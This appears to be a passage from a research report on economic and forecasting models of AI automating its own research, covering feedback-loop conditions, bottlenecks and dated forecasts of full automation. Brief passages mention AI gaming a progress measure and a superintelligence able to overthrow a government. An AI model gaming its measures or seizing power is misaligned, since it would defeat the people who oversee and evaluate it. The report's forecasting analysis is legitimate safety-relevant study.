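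When both improve, the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A fixed staff can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each gets more labour, and the ceiling rises without limit. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time the human-only share halves. Tadepalli can therefore ask how fast companies are automating research, which is easier to observe today than whether they will ever automate all of it.

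However, the acceleration would eventually end if the human-only share of tasks stopped shrinking. If that share stayed at 1%, research capacity could never exceed 100 times what the staff could do without agents if σ = 0, or about 130,000 times with Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61. An acceleration that isn't strictly self-sustaining could therefore still transform AI research before it ended.

### What the data imply

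Tadepalli shows that growth rates can be used in place of λ, β, η and μ, none of which can be observed directly. If progress was steady while AI companies expanded their staff, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So agents can sustain progress on their own if their efficiency grows at least as fast as research effort did.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and research effort by about 2.4, which are logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86. The efficiency returns are the ratio of these rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so efficiency is growing barely fast enough.

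The capability returns use Tadepalli's method for converting time horizons into an automated share:

$$r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}=\frac{1.31\times0.46\times1.93}{0.39\times0.86}\approx3.47$$

Here k is the tail index of task lengths, g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The factor s is the share of horizon growth that came from better software. The rest came from more computing power for training, which doesn't count when hardware is fixed. With this correction, the human-only share shrinks by about 69% a year instead of 92%. Tadepalli reports capability returns of 3.45, and the small difference comes from rounding the inputs.

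With σ = 0, the capability returns fall to about 1.35. Agents would still learn new tasks fast enough, but by a much smaller margin. If the tail index were also 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the returns would be only 0.54.

To allow for uncertainty in all six inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration. It depends on the ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

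### Why efficiency is the likelier constraint

The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above 1. It also means that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. Both conditions held in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

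The trouble is that estimates of this rate differ more than tenfold. Tadepalli averaged four of them, giving half the weight to how quickly open models were becoming cheaper to run at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. The result changes a great deal with other choices:

| How to measure growth | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 |
| Efficiency from the cost of running open models only | 1.36 |
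| Efficiency from gains that don't depend on scale only | 0.10 |
| Research effort includes computing power for experiments | 0.80 |

The very low figure, from Gundlach and colleagues, leaves out the gains that grow with a model's scale. A company with fixed hardware might not be able to repeat those gains. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because their supply of chips kept growing. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different methods.

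The last row may be the strongest reason to doubt that AI progress will accelerate. If AI companies' past gains depended on rapid growth in experiments as well as staff, agent labour has to replace growth in both.

Duplicated effort is another weak point, because the returns are calculated with a constant λ, however many agents there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption, which is standard in growth models, implausible. More researchers help only if the work divides into useful tasks that they can do at the same time. Both returns are proportional to λ, so a fall of about 7% in λ would bring the baseline efficiency returns down to 1. Agents might well duplicate more work than people do. On the nanoGPT speedrun, even agents built on different models mostly found the same ideas.

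The capability returns depend more on other assumptions. Tadepalli notes that no one has estimated σ between agents and researchers, and uses 0.61 from GATE, an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. The tail index is also weakly supported, because Tadepalli's data contain no direct evidence about months-long projects.

Efficiency could be the long-run constraint even if agents' missing skills are holding research back today. With Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research work and OpenAI running 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, skills seemed scarcer than chips. If hardware and staff stayed fixed and both of Tadepalli's baseline rates continued, chips would become scarcer within about three months if an agent-workday is worth a fifth of a researcher's, or three and a half years if it is worth a full day. These estimates are very rough and mix data from two companies, but they show how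 quickly the main constraint could change if agents learn new tasks faster than they become more efficient.

### Improvements just out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty get a different condition from their apple-picking model. In the dynamic version, each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach, and the improvements it finds make the next generation taller. Let y be the agents' height, on a scale where people reach 1, and let a be the share of apples that people and agents have picked so far. Then

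$$y_{t+1}=b\,\max(0,\;a_t-\bar{a})$$

The constant b is the height gained per apple, and ā is the number of apples people had to pick before they could build a useful agent.

Whether agents then improve faster and faster depends on how many apples grow just above their present reach. If f(y) is the density of apples at height y, progress by agents alone sustains itself when

$$f(y)\,b>1$$

Suppose b = 1 and a new generation reaches a height of 0.55, up from 0.50. If apples here are 1.5 times as dense as on an evenly covered tree, the extra 0.05 of height brings another 7.5% of all apples within reach. The next generation is therefore 0.075 taller and reaches 0.625, and the one after that gains 0.1125 and reaches about 0.74. If apples above 0.625 are only half as dense as on an even tree, the gains after that shrink to 0.056, 0.028 and so on. The agents then never get above 0.85, and only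 people can pick from the top of the tree.

An acceleration can therefore start and then fade without any change in how companies do research. The condition can also hold for one part of AI development, such as prompting, but not for another, such as pre-training, where tests are expensive.

The condition is harder to meet if people have already picked some of the apples above the agents' reach. Those improvements already helped make the current agents taller, so agents gain nothing by reaching them. If people have picked half of the apples just above the agents' reach, the density has to be twice as high as if they had picked none.

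We know very little about how possible improvements are distributed by difficulty. METR classified most of the nanoGPT speedrun's gains as shallow or moderate, which suggests that many improvements are relatively easy, but doesn't show how many are just beyond the ability of today's agents. Cunningham and Shetty call the dynamic model a proof of concept and don't use it to make a forecast.

Each step in the model is also a generation, not a month. If each generation gained 10% less height than the last but arrived in 20% less time, progress per month would speed up by about 12% with each generation. The total height gained would still approach a limit of ten times the first generation's gain. A faster pace over a year or two would therefore not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

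### The 0.15 threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming how people and agents combine. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the elasticities around the loop is greater than 1, progress speeds itself up:

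$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to about 1, because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last term, ε_C,A, is how much capabilities rise as algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, so tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points.

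The remaining term, ε_R,C, is the extra research effort from a more capable model. It must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so switching to a model that scores one ECI point higher must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if adopting it made research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for this elasticity. As a rough check, they take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about an elevenfold gain. If the true gain was only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the result is about 4% per point.

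However, a recent rise may not show in an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume the gain in early 2025 was roughly zero. If the first eight points also added nothing and the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the elasticity is probably increasing.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate that they list, which covers everything from pre-training to the software around a model, puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. That figure would double the return to research and cut the threshold to about 7%, so even the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year,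 the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Spending would provide another check. If research effort depends on agents in the way Cunningham and colleagues suggest, ε_R,C equals the agents' share of research spending multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how far a better model can replace more copies of a weaker one. Even at the top of that range, agents would need about half of all research spending for ε_R,C to reach 0.15. AI companies don't publish this share, and the range comes from a 2023 study of much older models. But half seems high for now, because experiments use so much computing power.

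Even if the condition holds today, it might not hold for long. If agents can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of computing power, Amdahl's law means they can't cut the total computing power by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary speedup a growth spurt, and expect agents to cause several because they are better at improving some parts of model training than others.

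An acceleration could also be narrow. Agents might quickly get better at optimising algorithms without improving much at tasks that are harder to check, such as most office work. This would be enough to keep the loop going, since it depends only on abilities that help with AI research.

METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by October. But Anthropic did not hold its hardware and staff fixed, so the estimate can't show whether AI's contribution would be enough with both held fixed.

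### Letting hardware and the economy grow

Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips and staff. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models this economic feedback along with a technological one, in which progress in one research sector makes others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, this happens within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

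World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts its model's threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks. The threshold is so low because the calculation assumes σ = 1, which rules out bottlenecks. In the task-based model, if agents can do 13% of tasks and σ = 1, every doubling of agent labour raises research capacity by about 9%, however many agents there already are. With σ = 0.5, an unlimited number of agents would raise capacity by only 32% in total.

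Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks matter, but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This requirement is close to Tadepalli's capability condition. The main difference is that hardware can grow in their model, so a company short of agents can buy more chips as well as make each agent cheaper to run. Slow efficiency progress is therefore less of an obstacle, although chip factories and power stations take years to build.

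### Too few agents or too little ability

Tadepalli disagrees with Cunningham and Shetty about what is scarce. In Tadepalli's calibration, agents learn new tasks quickly, and the main risk to an acceleration is that there won't be enough agent labour to do them all. Cunningham and Shetty assume that companies already have plenty of agents and that the limit is how capable those agents are.

Their models also imply different policies. Tadepalli calculates that reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% from the baseline would rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, so a government that wanted to prevent one could concentrate on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. In the apple-picking model, slowing that trend would achieve little, because agents have already picked everything they can reach and cheaper agents would find nothing more to pick.

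The models disagree partly because they define ability differently. Suppose a new agent proposes much better experiments than its predecessor. In the apple-picking model, it can reach higher. In Tadepalli's model, it would count as more *efficient*, because the old agent could already propose experiments and the model treats doing a task better like doing it with fewer resources. A lack of good ideas would then look like a lack of agents. The usual measures of efficiency could also miss much of the improvement, because they track the resources needed to reach a fixed score.

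The evidence from individual research problems favours Cunningham and Shetty. Agents in the shadow evaluations and METR's speedrun test gained little from additional spending once they had tried their best ideas. But an AI company has thousands of problems, and may not have enough agents to work on all of them. OpenAI's use of agents is growing rapidly, which suggests that its researchers still find additional agents worthwhile, although some of that growth may be waste. A company could test this by doubling the number of agents on a random selection of its projects while keeping the model the same. If those projects sped up much, the company would need more agents. If they hardly sped up, it would need better agents, more experiments or more people.

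## How forecasters get from partial to full automation

To forecast when AI will fully automate AI research, forecasters have to model how quickly agents take over the remaining human work and how much faster research goes in the meantime. In most of their models, AI's ability grows with *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. More effective compute lets agents do more of the research, which improves the training methods and raises effective compute again.

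### GATE and the gap between 20% and 100%

Epoch AI's GATE and an earlier model by Tom Davidson divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, both use comparisons with the human brain to estimate the effective compute needed to automate everything. They then estimate the gap between that amount and the amount needed for AI to do 20% of the tasks.

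If the gap is 10,000-fold and the tasks in between are evenly spread, each tenfold rise in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks, until all of them are automated. The automated share, along with the computing power for experiments and for running agents, determines how much research gets done. GATE also models how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress.

With its median settings, GATE predicts that an AI able to do almost everything will arrive in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but updating it for faster growth in computing power and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In both models, how long people and agents share the work depends heavily on the size of the gap between partial and full automation, which is hard to estimate before any AI has crossed it.

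### Coding first, then research taste

In 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. The group's AI Futures Model, from December 2025, divides the human contribution into coding and research taste. Research taste is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

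The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the model extrapolates METR's time horizon, adjusting for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with its own development. The model also allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, the model predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive in about 2029, or in 2034 if growth stayed exponential.

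Under the group's current definition, a company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It might still employ engineers, because people could be better than AI at some of the work.

Automating coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but the company still needs chips to run them. How much it learns from each experiment depends on research taste. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland estimate that the best researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher at a leading company. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and a median researcher chooses them. If coding became instant, the company could still run only 100. If the choices were as good as the best researchers', those 100 would be worth as much as 400 chosen by the median researcher.

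In the model, AI's taste also improves with effective compute. The forecasters had no direct measure of how fast it improves, so they estimated this from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Once AI's taste matches the top human researcher's, human researchers are obsolete.

The group also asked whether better taste alone could then keep research speeding up, a narrower version of Tadepalli's conditions. In the median case it couldn't, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster.

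### Dating the Automated Coder

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

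It is hard to say which of those two figures is right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so in a later update the AI Futures Project also used company revenue and coding uplift to date the milestone. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning the speedup multiplier minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled coders' speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings.

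| Settings | Time until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| A 32-fold speedup needed | 25 months |
| Speedup today only 1.2-fold | 33 months |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |

Forecasting from speedups has a big advantage over forecasting from time horizons, because uncertainty about the final speedup matters less than uncertainty about the present one. But the estimated growth rate of the speedup depends partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a 1.25-fold gain and, seven months later, a fourfold gain. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code and the two figures are different kinds of average.

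The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. Their agreement is some evidence that the forecast is robust, but the same people chose the settings for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa's alternative, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight. It doesn't use time horizons or treat taste as a separate skill. With C for computing power and the other symbols as before, progress in software is

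$$\dot{A}=\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{a}C^{c}A^{1-\beta}$$

If people work only on the tasks that agents can't do, agents are fast enough never to hold up the rest, and tasks don't substitute for each other at all (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0), then agents that do half the tasks double the effective amount of labour. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between coding tasks, equivalent to σ = 1/3. This raises the ceiling on effective labour from 2 to 2.8 times human labour at 50% automation, and from 100 to 1,000 times at 99%.

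The automated share follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(E/CA)^{v}}$$

Here CA is effective compute, E is the level at which agents can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa assumed that agents could do between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026, and that software was improving fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Together these raise effective compute 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant and agents started at 37.5%, the date of 99% automation would depend on v as follows:

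| Rise in effective compute that takes agents from 50% to 73% of tasks | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (Kwa's fastest) | Early 2029 |
| 17-fold (middle) | Late 2031 |
| 67-fold (Kwa's slowest) | Mid-2034 |

In the full model, automation speeds up growth, while ideas getting harder to find and slower chip growth after 2029 hold it back. The median date is 2032. Kwa found that slow automation alone pushes the median into 2036 only if agents need more than a 37-fold rise to get from 50% to 73%. A high β also delays automation, but even a β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. A date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β.

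The exponent a is small, about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges. Agents that do 99% of tasks multiply labour by 100 but the pace of progress by only about 2.6. In most simulations, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, mainly because computing power grows so much. The forecast therefore depends largely on hardware growth and is of little use for predicting what would happen if a company's hardware stayed fixed.

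Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, called the settings educated guesses, and did not have much confidence in the exact date. The model is mainly useful as a check on the AI Futures Model. Even without full automation or superhuman taste, the same broad trends lead to very high automation in the 2030s.

### Four pictures of the same evidence

At CSET's July 2025 workshop, people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed how automation might unfold. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. CSET's report describes four different pictures of how it might go.

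| Picture | Work left for people | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Shrinks towards nothing | Keeps speeding up, to 1,000 times the human-only pace or more |
| Fizzle | Shrinks | Levels off early because extra research effort yields too little |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that agents never learn | Continues at a manageable pace |
| Expanding pie | New tasks that keep appearing | May be very fast, but still needs people |

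Early data could fit any of these. In 2025, for example, frontier models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed it.

Rapid progress is also ambiguous evidence about when full automation will arrive. Agents that take over more tasks every month could speed up the automation of the rest. But the first tasks automated may be unusually easy to describe and check, in which case the company would just reach the hard ones sooner.

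Better access to data doesn't necessarily settle the matter. METR saw confidential evidence during its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, and reported that much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

If the same few tasks occupied researchers year after year, that would favour the Amdahl's law picture, whereas if researchers kept moving to new kinds of work, that would favour the expanding pie. Code review at Anthropic grew in this second way, but Claude now does it too, so AI may soon take over other new human tasks as well.

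### Dates and the reasons behind them

OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, but OpenAI's own data give a rough idea of how ambitious this one is. Agents' unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the success rate would reach about 92% by March 2028. Even then, these would be tasks that take a person a day at most and that a researcher has already decided are worth doing.

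The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he estimated that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues mainly from mathematics, where AI solved famous problems by persistently combining known ideas. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding and often value a proof for the theory it inspires, whereas an AI company mostly wants training to work better and will use a method nobody can explain. A long series of well-defined improvements could therefore be worth far more to an AI company than a similar series of solved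 conjectures is to mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Kokotajlo discuss whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. To produce, say, ten years of progress in six months, the feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not.

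Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, compared with Kokotajlo's 2027, but these dates exaggerate their disagreement. "Full automation" may cover much more than AI research, and someone with a median of 2040 can still take the next three years seriously. Patel notes that both men think society needs a plan.

The highest short-term estimates are conditional. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows development. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also now assume that AI companies move as fast as technically feasible. If a government restricted AI research, the actual date could be much later without either forecast being wrong.

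### Whether judgement improves with training

Agents learned to code partly because a program can check code automatically. If companies can train research taste the same way, the gap between an Automated Coder and a fully automated researcher could be short.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection by Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure of progress that an AI can't game, and that improving the score is easier. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training since 2019 than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and the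 use of artificial data, both ordinary machine-learning work.

This answer is good for pre-training, where prediction has been reliable for years, but less convincing for open-ended questions. In the shadow evaluations, agents failed partly because they chose poor tests for their own ideas, and they could not have used any existing measure to choose better ones.

Direct tests of taste give mixed results. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary work by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. As a result, Lifland raised the forecasting model's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves by about 10%. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on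 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Nobody carried out the proposals, so when a model disagreed with the researchers, the model may have been right. But the two results suggest that AI's taste is better where there is a clear answer to learn from. A forecaster who thinks most important research decisions have such an answer should expect full automation soon after coding is automated.

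### How hard the last tasks are

Kwa's curve never reaches 100%, while the AI Futures Model sets the upper limit of its coding automation curve at 105% by default, so the curve passes 100% at a finite level of ability. Little evidence supports either choice. Kwa's is more cautious, but the AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks.

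The speed of automation before that point matters more for the next few years, and Anthropic's data suggest it could be much higher than Kwa assumed. The share of research work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On Kwa's curve, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that rise would take about two years even at the fastest setting. If the share continued along the curve at Anthropic's pace, it would reach 99% around mid-2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

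Such a short trend is a weak basis for a forecast. Anthropic counts a task only once Claude leads it, so a modest improvement can add many similar tasks to the count at once. The remaining tasks may be much harder. CSET's report ranks research work from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and warns that there may be little data about the highest levels until shortly before full automation. Anthropic could make forecasting easier by publishing the trend for each kind of task separately, since a rise in choosing research directions would be far more informative than another rise in coding.

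### How much experiments limit progress

Experiments affect the speed of research and the date of full automation differently. In Kwa's model, changing the relative importance of labour and computing power barely moves the date, because both are growing quickly. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute to its model, its forecast for a superhuman coder moved back by only about a year.

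The limit matters much more if the supply of chips is fixed, as in the scenario that Erdil doubts. Agents could then supply far more labour but not more experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's evidence leaves it unclear how well labour can replace experiments. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. That would weaken the bottleneck, although the most valuable improvements may still take a lot of compute to test.

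Two forecasters could agree on when agents will be able to do all the research and still disagree about how quickly AI would improve afterwards. A forecaster who expects agents to learn much more from each experiment should expect a large acceleration, while one who expects the number of experiments to limit progress should expect a smaller one.

### How earlier forecasts are doing

A forecast can change a lot without much new evidence. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, but the December version predicted one in about 2032. The largest part of the change came from reducing the effect of early automation. The April model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research.

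Events have since moved closer to the original scenario. In its later 2026 update, the group estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group counts as a probable miss.

METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and the finding puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But Lorica notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic but may have been close for the industry as a whole.

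Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week, so its 80% horizon may be about a day. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach a working month around March 2028, so the forecast might still turn out to be narrowly right.

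Checking the next round of forecasts may be harder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would basically give up on measuring time horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much. METR hasn't given up, but Kinniment and colleagues relied mostly on estimates of how long their newest tasks would take a person.
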